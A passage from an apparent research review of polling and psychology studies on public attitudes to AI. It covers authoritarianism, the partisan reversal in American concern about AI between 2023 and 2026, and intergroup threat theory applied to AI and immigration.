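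The result for vehicles is harder to reconcile with Castelo and Ward, who found that socially conservative Americans saw more risk in driverless cars. The studies don't strictly contradict each other, because they differ in country, trait and question. Still, given their results, it is risky to treat authoritarianism and social conservatism as interchangeable when predicting views of AI.

Three American studies of facial recognition, all using opt-in MTurk samples, looked at surveillance more closely. The first two were surveys, in October 2019 and November 2020. Participants rated how risky and how beneficial the technology was for society, how worried they were about it and how much they favoured it. The four ratings correlated strongly enough to combine into a single acceptance score, so whatever predicts acceptance probably also predicts worry, in the opposite direction. The table shows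 the standardised coefficients, controlling for demographics, scientific knowledge and trust in science.

| Predictor of acceptance | 2019 survey (891 people) | 2020 survey (587 people) |
|---|---|---|
| RWA | 0.37 | 0.22 |
| Libertarianism | −0.12 | −0.17 |
| SDO | −0.08 | not significant |

Libertarianism here means objecting to government interference in people's lives. Libertarianism and RWA are both common on the American right, but they are associated with opposite views on facial recognition. A single conservatism score would have hidden much of this difference.

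The third study, in February 2021, was an experiment with 496 people. About half read that facial recognition makes more errors with racial minorities and could harm them. Their average acceptance of the technology was 2.49 on a five-point scale, compared with 2.94 among the rest. The size of this difference did not vary significantly with any of the three ideological measures.

SDO predicted acceptance among people who had read about the bias (β = 0.19) but not among the others, though the difference between the groups was not significant. Perhaps tolerance of inequality matters only once people know that a technology is unequal. With roughly 250 people in each group, a test for a difference between the two correlations would miss a true difference of 0.2 about 40% of the time, so the experiment is better evidence that the message worked on average than that it worked equally well on everyone.

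All of this supports the prediction about order, but facial recognition is an unusually favourable case because the authorities already have the technology and its main public use is catching people. The findings may not apply to a system that its own makers can't control.

### Danger to humanity

Almost nobody has studied how right-wing authoritarianism (RWA) relates to views about catastrophic risk from AI. The closest study seems to be *Cognitive impairment and danger to humanity, or personal assistant and learning tool?* (Jovančević, Cvetković and colleagues, October 2026), which asked people in Serbia and Germany about ChatGPT. One of its four scales measured how far people saw ChatGPT as a danger to humanity. This is a belief about a chatbot rather than a measure of worry, and it isn't quite about extinction risk.

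The researchers recruited their samples mostly through students and social media. The first study had 472 Serbian adults, 72% of them women, and analysed men and women separately. The second had 117 Serbs and 112 Germans.

| Sample | Link between RWA and seeing ChatGPT as a danger to humanity |
|---|---|
| Serbian women, first study | 0.13 |
| Serbian men, first study | 0.09 (not significant) |
| Serbs, second study | none in the final model |
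| Germans, second study | 0.12, by way of negative attitudes to AI |

The German figure is the product of two coefficients, 0.25 from RWA to negative attitudes and 0.46 from those attitudes to perceived danger. The first study's figures are for direct links, after accounting for people's general attitudes to AI.

These links are weak. At a correlation of 0.13, the more authoritarian of two people picked at random would see more danger 54% of the time. The estimates are also probably too high. The first model fitted the data badly, so Jovančević and colleagues added correlations between predictors and removed paths that were not significant. Estimates kept after this kind of selection tend to be inflated by chance, and the researchers call their analysis exploratory.

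In their abstract, they associate right-wing authoritarianism (RWA) among women with more positive views of ChatGPT, but their estimates associate it with greater perceived danger. Among the German respondents, RWA was associated with both negative attitudes to AI and seeing ChatGPT as a useful learning tool (β = 0.22), an ambivalence much like that of Asbrock's respondents.

Among the Serbian women, RWA was more strongly linked to perceived danger in those who did better on a short test of knowledge about AI. The coefficients imply a link of roughly 0.25 for women one standard deviation above average on the test and almost none for those one standard deviation below. This is one of many interactions in the model, so it may not replicate, but it doesn't support the idea that authoritarians fear AI because they don't understand it.

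SDO had no direct link with perceived danger in any of the final models. This is weak evidence that the two are unrelated, because the SDO scale had only three items and they correlated weakly with each other (Cronbach's alpha was 0.36 in the first study). If the scale's reliability was 0.36, a true correlation of 0.2 would appear as 0.12, even if perceived danger were measured perfectly.

### Authoritarian countries and authoritarian people

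People in less democratic countries are more favourable to AI. *Democracy and AI Acceptance* (Kiss and Rosa-García, 2025) compared average answers from 47 countries with each country's score on the Economist Intelligence Unit's democracy index, which runs from 0 to 10. The answers came from an online survey completed by 48,340 adults between November 2024 and January 2025. The table shows how much the average rating changed with each extra point on the index.

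| Outcome | Democracy score alone | With all controls |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance of AI | −0.133 | −0.046 |
| Perceived trustworthiness of AI | −0.173 | −0.068 |
| Trust in AI | −0.179 | −0.044 (not significant) |

On its own, the democracy score accounted for nearly half of the differences between countries in acceptance. Adding controls, including age, education, income per head and knowledge of AI, weakened the link by about two-thirds. The pattern held when Kiss and Rosa-García left out China, Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Egypt, and when they used democracy scores from 2017, before the AI boom. However, 47 countries is a small sample for the full model, which has 11 coefficients.

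They suggest, as one possible explanation, that people who are used to deferring to authority also accept decisions from opaque machines. This is a claim about individuals, and country averages can't establish it. Suppose authoritarians in country A rate AI 5 and everyone else there rates it 6, while in country B the ratings are 3 and 4. If 70% of people in A are authoritarian and 30% in B, the averages are 5.3 and 3.7. The country with more authoritarians is more favourable to AI, even though authoritarians in both countries are less favourable than their neighbours. Statisticians call the mistake of drawing conclusions about individuals from group averages the ecological fallacy.

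Something other than authoritarian attitudes would have to make country A more favourable to AI overall. For example, its economy may be growing fast, its government may promote AI heavily, or people may hesitate to criticise what the government promotes. Kiss and Rosa-García control for income but not for any of these factors, and they caution that their results are correlations between countries.

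The mismatch also appears in real data. In *Conditional Values*, Flanders and Nungsari (2026) used the World Values Survey, an international survey of beliefs and values, to analyse whether people in 24 countries thought AI was good or bad for humanity. Among individuals, the strongest predictor of a favourable view was believing that science and technology make the world better. Yet the group of countries where this belief was weakest (Bangladesh, Egypt, Indonesia and Morocco) had the highest share of favourable views, at 66% of those who gave an opinion. This may partly reflect who had heard enough about AI to answer, especially in Egypt and Indonesia.

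Flanders and Nungsari also combined 20 questions into a measure of how much people prioritise authority, obedience, security, punishment and force. This is the closest measure to RWA in their data, and they report no reliable link between it and views of AI. They compared people with others in the same country, which avoids the problem with national averages. However, their model also included ten other measures of values and social position, including distance from religious authority, and these may have accounted for part of any link.

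### Is fear of AI an authoritarian reaction?

Some people dismiss fear of AI as an authoritarian reaction to change. They would be right only if authoritarians were more afraid of AI than other people, and by enough that most people who fear AI were authoritarian.

The evidence for any difference is thin. It consists mainly of small links in the Serbian and German samples, which the much larger study by Flanders and Nungsari does not support. For surveillance, the claim is reversed, since people low in RWA were more worried about facial recognition. Authoritarians are less likely to fear that AI could give a government too much power over its citizens.

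Even if the link between RWA and concern were real, it would be too weak to justify describing concerned people as authoritarian. If the correlation were 0.13 and 52% of people were concerned, as in Pew's latest American figure, about 57% of people one standard deviation above the average on RWA would be concerned, compared with about 47% of people one standard deviation below it.

A stronger link could still turn up for concern about extinction or loss of control, because no study seems to have asked a large random sample about those risks and also given them a full RWA scale. The direction of such a link is also hard to predict. A machine that escaped human control would no longer obey any established authority, which should alarm people who value obedience. But the warnings come largely from scientists and technology companies, and whether authoritarians believe them may depend on whether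 they see those sources as authorities.

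## Party loyalty and the reversal of the American partisan gap

American Republicans were clearly more concerned about AI than Democrats in 2023 but less concerned by 2026. Party loyalty can explain such a quick reversal better than slow-changing traits such as conservatism and authoritarianism, because people can stay with a party and change their opinions when its leaders do.

### Party identity and elite cues

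Party identity is a sense of belonging to a party, while ideology is a set of views about what government and society should be like. In the United States the two overlap heavily, but a Republican may want higher taxes on the rich, and a conservative who dislikes Donald Trump may refuse to be called a Republican. Pollsters usually ask people whether they think of themselves as a Republican, a Democrat or an independent. Many then ask independents which party they lean towards and count these "leaners" as members of that party.

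An elite cue is a signal from party leaders or partisan media about what their side thinks. Someone who has never studied AI policy may treat a trusted politician's view as useful information, while someone else may adopt the same view because disagreeing would feel disloyal. Cues can also repel people, so a Democrat who hears Trump praise AI may like AI less.

If cues from party leaders drive concern about AI, people should change their minds after leaders take sides. Committed partisans should move more than independents, and the direction should depend on what the leaders said. But politicians also read polls, so leaders may have followed voters when the two agree. It therefore matters whether each survey took place before or after leaders took sides.

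### Concern by party since 2021

The table below shows, by party, how people answered Pew's question about concern and excitement. The Democratic figures from 2021 onwards come from Pew Research Center's November 2025 analysis, which also reports that Republican concern had fallen by 9 points since 2023. The Republican figure for 2021 is approximate and comes from Tech Brew's *Republicans and Democrats agree on one thing* (2025), which puts that year's gap at about 15 points. Pew counts people who lean toward a party as members of it throughout.

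| Fieldwork | All adults | Republicans | Democrats | More concerned party |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | 37% | mid-40s | 31% | Republicans, by about 15 points |
| July–August 2023 | 52% | 59% | 46% | Republicans, by 13 points |
| June 2025 | 50% | 50% | 51% | level |
| June 2026 | 52% | 49% | 56% | Democrats, by 7 points |

Between 2021 and 2023, concern about AI rose by roughly 15 points among both Republicans and Democrats. OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, partway through this period.

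Between 2023 and 2026, concern fell by 10 points among Republicans and rose by 10 among Democrats, which is why the national figure was 52% in both years. Nearly all of the Republican fall had happened by June 2025, while Democratic concern rose by 5 points before that date and by another 5 in the following year.

The Democratic lead in 2026 is probably real. Pew Research Center (2026) surveyed 3,488 adults that June, with a margin of error of 1.8 points. Each party makes up a bit less than half of the sample, so the margin of error for the difference between them is about 4 points, which is smaller than the 7-point lead. The 5-point rise among Democrats since 2025 is also slightly more than chance would usually produce, but the 1-point fall among Republicans could easily be noise.

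People switching parties, rather than changing their minds about AI, could explain only a small part of the change. If a tenth of Republicans in 2026 had replaced people who left the party, and the newcomers were 30 points less likely to be concerned than those they replaced, Republican concern would have fallen by 3 points, not 10.

Party is a weak predictor of an individual's answer. A 7-point difference between two groups of equal size corresponds to a correlation of about 0.07, so party accounts for about 0.5% of the variance. In 2023 the correlation was about 0.13 in the other direction. The reversal is still politically important because parties write laws and run campaigns.

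### Fear of extinction among liberals and conservatives

YouGov has asked a narrower question, about concern that AI could cause the end of humanity. *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned in 2023. By September 2026, 61% of liberals and 44% of conservatives were concerned. YouGov's samples are opt-in, so the change over time is more informative than the exact levels.

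Pew's and YouGov's results mostly agree when we compare Republicans with Democrats and conservatives with liberals, even though Republicans became 10 points less concerned in Pew's surveys and conservatives barely changed in YouGov's.

| | Pew, Republicans and Democrats | YouGov, conservatives and liberals |
|---|---|---|
| Gap in 2023 | Right more concerned by 13 points | Right more concerned by 3 points |
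| Gap in 2026 | Left more concerned by 7 points | Left more concerned by 17 points |
| Change in the gap | 20 points | 20 points |
| Average change of the two groups | 0 points | +9 points |

The right moved by the same amount relative to the left in both series, though the exact match is luck, given the sampling error in both. Fear of extinction rose by an average of 9 points across the two ideological groups, while Pew's measure of general unease did not rise on average across the two parties. Conservatives' concern may therefore have stayed flat because growing public discussion of catastrophe pushed it up while the right's growing enthusiasm for AI pushed it down. Both influences would have pushed liberals' concern up.

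Differences between the questions could produce this pattern. Pew asks people to weigh concern against excitement, while YouGov's question about the end of humanity doesn't involve excitement. A Republican who has started using a chatbot at work and likes it might move from "more concerned" in 2023 to "equally concerned and excited" in 2026 without becoming less worried, and still give YouGov the same answer.

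Some evidence suggests that Republicans did warm to AI more than Democrats. In the Axios Harris Poll 100, an annual survey of company reputations, 44% of Republicans and 35% of Democrats said their opinion of AI had become more positive over the past year (The Washington Times, May 2026). People are not good at remembering how their opinions have changed, and partisans may be reporting what their side thinks now. Still, the difference is in the direction that would reconcile Pew's results with YouGov's.

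The comparison also mixes ideological groups with parties. Some conservatives are Democrats or independents, who have less reason to follow a Republican president. If party loyalty were the only influence, the gap between ideological groups should have changed less than the gap between parties. The two gaps changed by the same amount. This may mean that ideology and party now overlap too much for a difference to appear, or that politics influences fear of extinction more than general unease.

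### The gap over "very serious" risks

The widest partisan gap comes from a poll that YouGov ran for *The Economist* on 18–21 September 2026, in which 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious (YouGov, *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly*, 2026). The 24-point gap between Democrats and Republicans is more than three times as large as Pew's in June.

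These results are not comparable enough to show that the gap tripled over the summer. People can judge an AI risk very serious without feeling worried. The poll also reports independents separately, while Pew assigns most of them to a party, which brings the parties closer together. If a third of each party in Pew's sense were independents who answered like independents in general, the Democratic figure would be about 50% and the Republican figure about 34%, and the gap would shrink from 24 points to 16. The true adjustment is probably smaller, because independents who lean towards a party tend to resemble its members.

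Even so, a gap of 24 points corresponds to a correlation of about 0.24 between party and the answer, if independents are left out. This is larger than most of the correlations between personality or ideology and views of AI, apart from the one between authoritarianism and support for facial recognition. If the gap lasts, party will have become one of the better predictors of how Americans judge the risks of AI, although it barely predicted general concern in June 2025.

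Travis M. concluded in October 2025 that AI had not yet become politicized. That was a fair description of worry about AI at the time, but trust in the government to regulate AI had already split along party lines.

### Which party governs

Trump returned to the presidency on 20 January 2025. If people worry less about a technology when their own party is in charge of it, Republican concern should have fallen after that date and Democratic concern should have risen.

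The clearest evidence that this happens concerns trust in regulators. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) compares a Pew survey of 5,119 adults in February 2026 with one from 2024, when Joe Biden was president. Pew also surveyed 3,605 adults in March 2025, using a slightly different question.

| Little or no trust in the U.S. or its government to regulate AI effectively | Republicans | Democrats |
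|---|---|---|
| 2024, under Biden | 70% | 54% |
| March 2025, under Trump (different wording) | 38% | 56% |
| February 2026, under Trump | 61% | 74% |

Republicans were more distrustful than Democrats by 16 points under Biden. Under Trump, Democrats were more distrustful, by 18 points in March 2025 and 13 in February 2026. The gap had reversed by about two months after the inauguration, before most people could have judged how the new administration was regulating AI, so many respondents were probably telling Pew what they thought of the government in general.

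Democrats still had faith in regulation itself. In the same March 2025 survey, Pew Research Center found that 54% of Democrats trusted the European Union to regulate AI effectively, compared with 36% who trusted the United States. Among Republicans, 33% trusted the EU and 54% trusted the United States. Attitudes to the US government at the time can explain both results more easily than attitudes to government in general.

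In March 2025, 38% of Republicans told Pew they distrusted "the U.S.", and 11 months later 61% said they lacked confidence in "the U.S. government". The two figures can't be compared directly because the wording changed, and Republicans may like the government a good deal less than the country. So the rise may not mean that they became disillusioned with Trump's policy on AI.

Trust in the government accounts for only part of the change in concern, and probably a small part. If people with no confidence in the government were 20 percentage points more likely than everyone else to be concerned about AI, Democrats' 20-point loss of confidence would add 4 points to their concern, and Republicans' 9-point recovery would subtract about 2 from theirs. Together, these shifts would explain about 6 points of the 20-point change in the gap. The assumed difference is generous, because Rafe and colleagues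 found only weak links between particular worries about AI and views of its regulation.

Partisans may also worry less when their side governs for reasons unrelated to regulation. People tend to feel better about the economy, and about the country's future, when their party is in power. A simple model shows how large this effect would have to be. Let c be the number of points by which Republicans are normally more concerned than Democrats, whoever is president, and g the size of the effect of being out of power:

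- Republican lead under a Democratic president = c + g
- Republican lead under a Republican president = c − g

The Republican lead was 13 points in 2023 and −7 in 2026, which gives c = 3 and g = 10. On these figures, Republicans would be slightly more concerned by nature, but which party held the presidency would matter much more. The model also predicts a lead of −7 in June 2025, but the actual lead was −1. Either people had not fully responded to the change of government after almost five months, or something else raised Democratic concern in the following year. A model with two unknowns can always fit two surveys perfectly, so the fit to the 2023 and 2026 surveys is no evidence that the model is right.

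Republican concern fell between August 2023 and June 2025. This period includes Trump's election and his first months back in office, but Biden was president for most of it. The timing is therefore consistent with the change of government having caused the drop, but is only weak evidence that it did.

### What the leaders said

The government's message about AI changed when the presidency changed hands. The Washington Times describes an administration that values progress in AI, favours deregulation and national competitiveness, and has reversed earlier federal oversight. Trump has also resisted calls to slow AI down, arguing that this would give China an advantage (Ortutay and Sanders, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, Associated Press, October 2026).

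A Republican who takes cues from Trump would learn from this that AI is a national asset and that the greater danger is falling behind, but not necessarily that AI is safe. A September 2026 Politico poll, summarised in *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026), fits this reading. In the poll, 63% of respondents saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity, but they were split on whether it was acceptable to slow down and perhaps fall behind other countries. Trump's voters were particularly likely to prioritise staying ahead.

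The argument about China may have given Republicans a reason to accept the risk without reducing their fear of extinction. That would help explain why 44% of conservatives were still concerned about the end of humanity in September 2026, almost the same share as in 2023. If so, polls on slowing down AI would show a larger partisan gap than polls on whether AI is dangerous. The "very serious" question fits this account poorly, because it is also about danger but divides the parties sharply.

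Not all of Trump's supporters follow him on this issue. Ortutay and Sanders report that 67% of adults disapproved of how he was handling AI. If Republicans and their leaners make up 45% of adults, and every other adult disapproved, at least 12 of those 67 points would have to come from Republicans, which is more than a quarter of the party. Some of the other adults must have approved or given no answer, so the share of Republicans who disapproved is probably higher.

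Among Democrats, the timing makes it less likely that party leaders started the change. Mills and Curi (2026), in *Democrats see AI hate as winning issue heading into 2028*, reported on 30 October that Democrats were turning anxiety about AI into a rallying cry for the next presidential campaign. By then, concern among Democratic voters had been rising since 2021, and Pew's June survey and YouGov's September polls were finished. Politicians who adopt an issue because it looks like a winner are following public opinion. They may widen the partisan gap from now on, but they can't have produced the gap that the earlier surveys measured. However, individual Democrats had criticised AI before October, and data centres had become an issue in several midterm races, so voters may have heard earlier, less coordinated cues.

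Democrats could also have responded to Trump by moving away from whatever he supported. This would explain why their concern rose by another 5 points after June 2025 while Republican concern hardly changed, and how Democrats could take a side before their own leaders had agreed on one.

Voters did not have a settled view of which party was better on AI. Three polls within about a month gave three different answers:

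- On 15 September, Rothschild (2026), in *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI*, reported that a New York Times/Siena poll gave Republicans a small edge on which party voters trusted more to handle AI.
- On 22 September, Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats* gave Democrats a significant advantage among voters.
- On 8 October, Ortutay and Sanders reported that few Americans thought either party had an advantage.

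Most voters know where the parties stand on issues they have fought over for decades, such as abortion. On AI, they seem to know little more than that Trump favours moving fast, which is one reason to expect that the partisan gap could change again.

### Distrust of technology companies

Castelo and Ward thought conservatives might have been wary of AI because they disliked the companies that made it. If so, the gap could have reversed because the companies moved closer to a Republican president, which led Republicans to trust them more and Democrats to trust them less.

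Trust in AI companies did change along party lines. In 2024, 60% of Republicans and 59% of Democrats had little or no confidence in American companies to develop and use AI responsibly. Gottfried and colleagues found that by February 2026 the figures were 53% and 65%. The national figure was 59% in both years because the parties' opposite shifts again offset each other. In the Axios Harris ratings, the parties also held roughly the same view of AI companies in 2024 and very different views in 2026. The Washington Times writes that Democrats now have "almost no favorable view" of them, which is probably too strong, since 35% of Democrats in the same poll said they had become more positive about AI.

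Distrust of AI companies does not explain the earlier gap well, however. Republicans were 13 points more concerned than Democrats in the summer of 2023, but the parties distrusted AI companies equally in 2024. If distrust explained the 2023 gap, Republicans would have had to be more distrustful than Democrats that year and then lose most of that extra distrust within about a year, before Trump took office. Conservatives may have disliked Google and Facebook in 2021 without this greatly affecting their concern about AI.

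The explanation is more plausible for the period since 2024, but it isn't clearly separate from the change of government. Confidence in companies split by party after Trump returned to office and embraced the industry. A Democrat who distrusts AI companies because they are close to Trump is responding to both the companies and the president. The partisan gap over companies also changed by only 13 points, compared with 29 for the gap over government regulation, which suggests that people were reacting more to the change of government than to the companies.

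People in both parties are suspicious of technology companies in general. St. Aubin (2026), in *Majority of Americans Say Social Media Companies, News Outlets Have Too Much*, found that about seven in ten Americans thought social media companies had too much power in politics. Neither party includes that many Americans, so people on both sides must share this view.

### Jobs and events

Fear of losing jobs to AI has grown, but there is little sign that it caused the parties to diverge. The share of Americans who expect AI to lead to fewer jobs rose from 64% in 2024 to 71% in June 2026, according to Pew surveys reported by TechSpot. Ortutay and Sanders found that most Republicans and most Democrats agreed that the government should protect workers. A fear that both parties share can raise overall concern, but it can open a gap between them only if it grows faster or matters more in one party.

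Age may have contributed a little. McClain and Park found that concern among young adults kept rising, and young adults lean Democratic. If a fifth of Democrats are under 30, a 10-point rise in concern among them would add 2 points to the Democratic total. A similar rise among young Republicans would also add something to the Republican total, which did not rise.

Events have the same limitation as job fears. Frightening news reaches people in both parties, so it should raise concern in both unless they interpret it differently. After the release of ChatGPT, when neither party had a clear position on AI, concern rose by about the same amount in each. In 2026 there was plenty of alarming news, and by autumn the heads of leading AI companies were calling for a slowdown, yet only liberals had become more concerned about the end of humanity. The difference suggests that party cues now affect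 how people respond to news about AI, though YouGov and Pew asked different questions, and two periods are little evidence for a general rule.

Some of these events also came too late to explain Pew's results from June. Public warnings in September, for example, may be part of the reason the gaps in YouGov's polls that month were so large, but they came after Pew's survey.

### Would the gap reverse again?

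The change of government and Trump's support for AI fit the timing of the reversal better than jobs, events or distrust of companies do. Their effects can't be separated using surveys alone, because both began on the same day. Pew's question dates from 2021, so its surveys cover only one president from each party, and the Republican was the one who campaigned for faster AI development.

The two explanations make different predictions about what would happen under a future Democratic president who wanted to restrain AI. If being out of power makes people worry, Republicans should become the more concerned party again. If people follow their leaders' positions, Democrats should stay more concerned even with their own party in charge. An experiment could give an answer sooner by telling a random half of a Republican sample that Trump supports faster AI development and comparing their concern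 with that of the other half. Many would already know his position, though, so the experiment would understate the effect.

The comparison with Canada is another reason not to assume that any link between party and attitudes toward AI is permanent. People who believed that new technology mainly replaces workers were more likely to vote for the right in the United States but for the left in Canada, so it seems to matter which party represents workers who fear replacement. A party can also attract people with this belief and still become less concerned about AI than its rival, as the Republicans did in the United States.

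## Threat from outgroups and the perception of AI as one

A worker who loses a job to a machine could blame the machine, the company that installed it, or immigrants who compete for the jobs that remain. Psychologists often study such reactions using intergroup threat theory, which describes how people come to see an outgroup (a group they don't belong to) as a danger to their own group.

The theory distinguishes realistic threats, which endanger a group's jobs, resources, power or safety, from symbolic threats, which endanger its values, identity or distinctness. An illustrator who expects to lose commissions to image generators perceives a realistic threat. If she has plenty of work but feels that machines are devaluing something only humans used to do, she perceives a symbolic threat.

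The theory is about perceived threats, whether or not the perceptions are accurate. *Testing Intergroup Threat Theory* cites German research in which people's attitudes to immigrants depended on their estimate of the number of immigrants rather than the actual number. *Migrations in Italy and Perceptions of Ethnic Threat* summarises an earlier version of the theory that also included intergroup anxiety, or unease about dealing with members of another group.

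Researchers have used these ideas to support three claims about AI that are easy to confuse:

- People see AI itself as an outgroup.
- People who are hostile to human outgroups also fear AI.
- Fear of automation changes how hostile people are to human outgroups.

Each of these could be true without the others. For example, someone who welcomes immigrants may still think of AI as an alien rival.

### Do people see AI as an outgroup?

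Gabbiadini, Manfredi and colleagues (2026), in *When the Source Is Artificial*, showed 138 people, nearly all Italian, a nine-second video of a basketball going through a hoop. They told half that an AI system had made the video and the other half that a professional had filmed it. Some participants saw a flawed version, in which the ball passed through the rim if the video was labeled as AI-made, or the footage was shaky and pixelated if it was labeled as human-made. The rest saw the same good video, with only the label changed.

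| Rating, from 1 to 7 | AI label | Human label |
|---|---|---|
| Negative emotions about who made the video | 2.65 | 1.88 |
| AI as a threat to human identity | 4.20 | 3.53 |

The label made no significant difference to realistic threat, intergroup anxiety or willingness to use AI tools. With about 70 people per label, the study would miss a true difference of 0.3 standard deviations more than half the time, so these null results are weak evidence that the label has no effect. A short clip of a basketball was also unlikely to change people's views on unemployment.

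Flaws in the video made no significant difference either. Gabbiadini and colleagues had thought visible errors might make AI seem less competent and so less threatening, as they might with a human rival.

They did find an indirect link. The AI label was linked to more negative emotions, which were linked to more intergroup anxiety, which was linked to less willingness to use AI. However, they measured emotions, anxiety and willingness after the video, so the causal order among the three is an assumption. Their anxiety scale measured how uncomfortable people would feel interacting with AI, so anyone who finds computers confusing could score high without thinking of AI as a group.

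Participants also barely distinguished realistic threat from identity threat. Their ratings of the two correlated at 0.80, or about 0.95 after allowing for measurement error. The distinction may help describe what people fear about AI but be less useful for identifying differences between worried people.

Some questionnaires apply the theory even more loosely. *Did Artificial Intelligence Invade Humans?*, a study of medical AI, measures symbolic threat partly by asking patients whether AI would overlook what is special about their condition. A patient could have the same complaint about a badly designed form, so the question doesn't necessarily measure a perceived threat from an outgroup.

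A stronger test is to vary the features that would make AI seem like a rival and see whether people feel more threatened. Pauketat, Shank and colleagues (2025), in *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI*, ran four preregistered experiments with 2,702 people. They described an AI as autonomous (able to govern itself), sentient (able to feel), both or neither. Describing it as autonomous made people see AI in general as more threatening. Describing it as sentient had inconsistent effects on threat but did more than autonomy to make people think AI deserved moral consideration. Autonomy had no effect on support for AI regulation, another sign that feeling threatened by AI is different from wanting to limit it.

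Seeing AI as autonomous also makes people more suspicious of it. In *Suspicious of AI?*, Zhao, van Prooijen and colleagues (2025) studied conspiracy beliefs about AI, such as the belief that AI will oppress humanity or that the authorities will use it to do so. They expected these beliefs to be stronger when people see AI as highly autonomous and as having little interdependence with humans.

This pattern appeared in a survey of 300 people and in two experiments, each with 400 participants, that varied how autonomous and interdependent AI seemed. A fourth study repeated one of the experiments with 400 Americans and 397 people in China and replicated the findings, though participants in the two countries differed in their conspiracy beliefs. In most cases, perceived threat to society statistically accounted for the effects.

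These results fit the theory, since people could see an independent agent with its own goals as a hostile outgroup. They also fit a simpler explanation. A machine that nobody controls is more dangerous than one that somebody controls, and people may worry about it as they would about a lorry without brakes.

*First-Person Plural (Versus Singular) Pronoun Use* (2025) links the use of "we" rather than "I" to a greater perception of AI threat. Saying "we" may make people think of humans as a group and machines as an outgroup, or it may just shift their attention from their own lives to society. Travis M.'s participants were more concerned about AI's effects on society than on their own lives, although neither question presented humans and machines as opposing groups.

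If AI threatens people because it is outside their group, those who feel it is part of themselves should feel less threatened. *Beyond Overlap* reports that people who identified with AI saw it as less threatening, but only if they also felt that it was part of who they were. Among those who felt this least, identifying with AI was associated with seeing it as slightly more threatening. These findings are correlational, so it may be that people who already feel safe with AI find it easier to see it as part of themselves.

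These findings are decent evidence that people can react to AI as they would to a threatening stranger, particularly when a researcher describes it as acting alone. They don't show that most people who worry about AI think of it this way.

### Do people who dislike outgroups also fear AI?

There is little direct evidence on this claim, and the few relevant studies have conflicting results. The most direct test is the first study in *Could a Rising Robot Workforce Make Humans Less Prejudiced?* (Jackson, Castelo and Gray, 2020). The researchers asked 181 people on MTurk how anxious various groups made them, including robots, immigrants, and people of a different race, religion or sexual orientation. People who were more anxious about robots tended to be less anxious about the human groups (r = −0.18) and less prejudiced against immigrants (r = −0.25).

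The way the researchers processed the answers makes these results hard to interpret. Before running their regressions, they subtracted each person's average answer from all of that person's answers, to correct for the habit of choosing high or low numbers whatever the question. They don't make clear whether they also did this before calculating the correlations. If one person answers 6 to everything and another answers 2 to everything, both score zero throughout after the subtraction, although the first may really be anxious about both robots and immigrants.

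The subtraction also creates negative correlations, because answers that must add up to zero can't all be high. With 15 unrelated questions, it alone would produce an average correlation of −1/14, or about −0.07, between pairs of answers. The study can suggest that some people fear robots instead of immigrants, but not that people who are more hostile to outgroups are less afraid of robots than other people are.

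Larger surveys suggest the opposite. *感知机器人威胁降低亲社会倾向* ("Perceived robot threat reduces prosocial tendencies"; Xu, Zhang and Yu, 2025) used a 2012 survey of 26,751 people in the European Union. Those who saw robots as more of a threat were less supportive of the EU's humanitarian aid to people outside it (r = −0.15). A small link remained after controlling for country, education and general attitude to robots. However, people can be less supportive of foreign aid without being hostile to foreigners, and some respondents may just have disliked the EU.

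In *Concerns About Automation and Negative Sentiment Toward Immigration*, Gamez-Djokic and Waytz (2020) analysed seven American and European survey datasets from between 1986 and 2017. People who thought automation was worse for workers tended to have more negative attitudes to immigrants. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Automation Fuels Anti-Immigration Fears*, this held after adjusting for political ideology and for worries about other threats to employment, such as inflation and offshoring. Gamez-Djokic and Waytz were studying how fear of automation affects attitudes to immigrants, but the correlation is equally good evidence that hostility to immigrants makes people readier to fear automation.

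None of these studies asked about extinction or loss of control, and all their data predate ChatGPT. The political pattern has changed since then. Conservatives were more afraid of illegal immigration than liberals were in the survey of fears that Jost and colleagues examined, but by September 2026 liberals were more concerned than conservatives about AI ending humanity. If both differences hold today, Americans who fear immigration may be slightly less afraid of AI than other Americans. Perceived danger from AI also had weak or no links to right-wing authoritarianism (RWA) and social dominance orientation (SDO), which is another reason to doubt that general hostility to outgroups explains much of the concern about AI.

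### Does fear of automation change attitudes to immigrants?

Robots could plausibly increase or reduce hostility between groups of people. If machines leave fewer jobs, workers may become more hostile to anyone who competes for them. But a common rival could also make the differences between humans seem less important. Only the second argument requires people to see robots as an outgroup, since competition for jobs could cause hostility even if people see robots as mere equipment.

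#### Evidence that hostility rises

Gamez-Djokic and Waytz reported 12 studies with 31,581 participants. Besides the seven survey analyses, four studies linked concern about automation to support for restrictive immigration policies. Perceptions of immigrants as a realistic and a symbolic threat statistically accounted for the link. This mediation explains less than it seems to, because one of the threat questions was whether immigrants should be eligible for the same health care benefits as poor Americans, which is nearly a question about immigration policy.

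In the last study, participants imagined a company that had to lay off workers to cut costs. Some read that it would restructure and shrink certain departments, and others that it would automate tasks. The Association for Psychological Science reports that participants in the automation group chose to lay off a larger percentage of the immigrants. Because this was an experiment, it is better evidence of causation than the surveys. But some participants may have assumed that immigrants did more of the jobs that machines could take over, so their choices may reflect a belief about the company rather than hostility.

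Studies of workers' actual exposure to automation have similar results. *Misattributed blame* found that American workers whose jobs were at higher risk of automation were more likely to favour limits on immigration in 2016, and argues that they blame foreigners for losses that machines cause. The Institute for the Future of Work's *Jobs at risk?* summarises research by Kaihovaara and Im, which found that attitudes to immigration were much more strongly related to the risk of automation than to the risk of offshoring. However, workers can be at risk without knowing it, so these findings do not show how fear of automation is related to attitudes to immigration.

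In three studies, the political scientist Baobao Zhang told people that automation was a much bigger risk to jobs, to see whether this would correct any mistaken blame of immigrants. Axios' *Automation, immigration and fear* (2019) reports that their views on immigration and trade didn't change.

#### Evidence that hostility falls

Jackson and colleagues followed their survey with five experiments. They expected thinking about robots to increase panhumanism, their term for feeling close to all other humans, which would in turn reduce prejudice.

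| Study | Participants | How robots came up | Effect on prejudice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 323 | News article about robots taking jobs, compared with one calling this a myth | Slightly lower on three measures, one of them not significant |
| 3 | 599 | Rating a humanoid robot, as well as human outgroups, as a doctor, politician or child's spouse | Human outgroups rated 7.7 points higher out of 100 |
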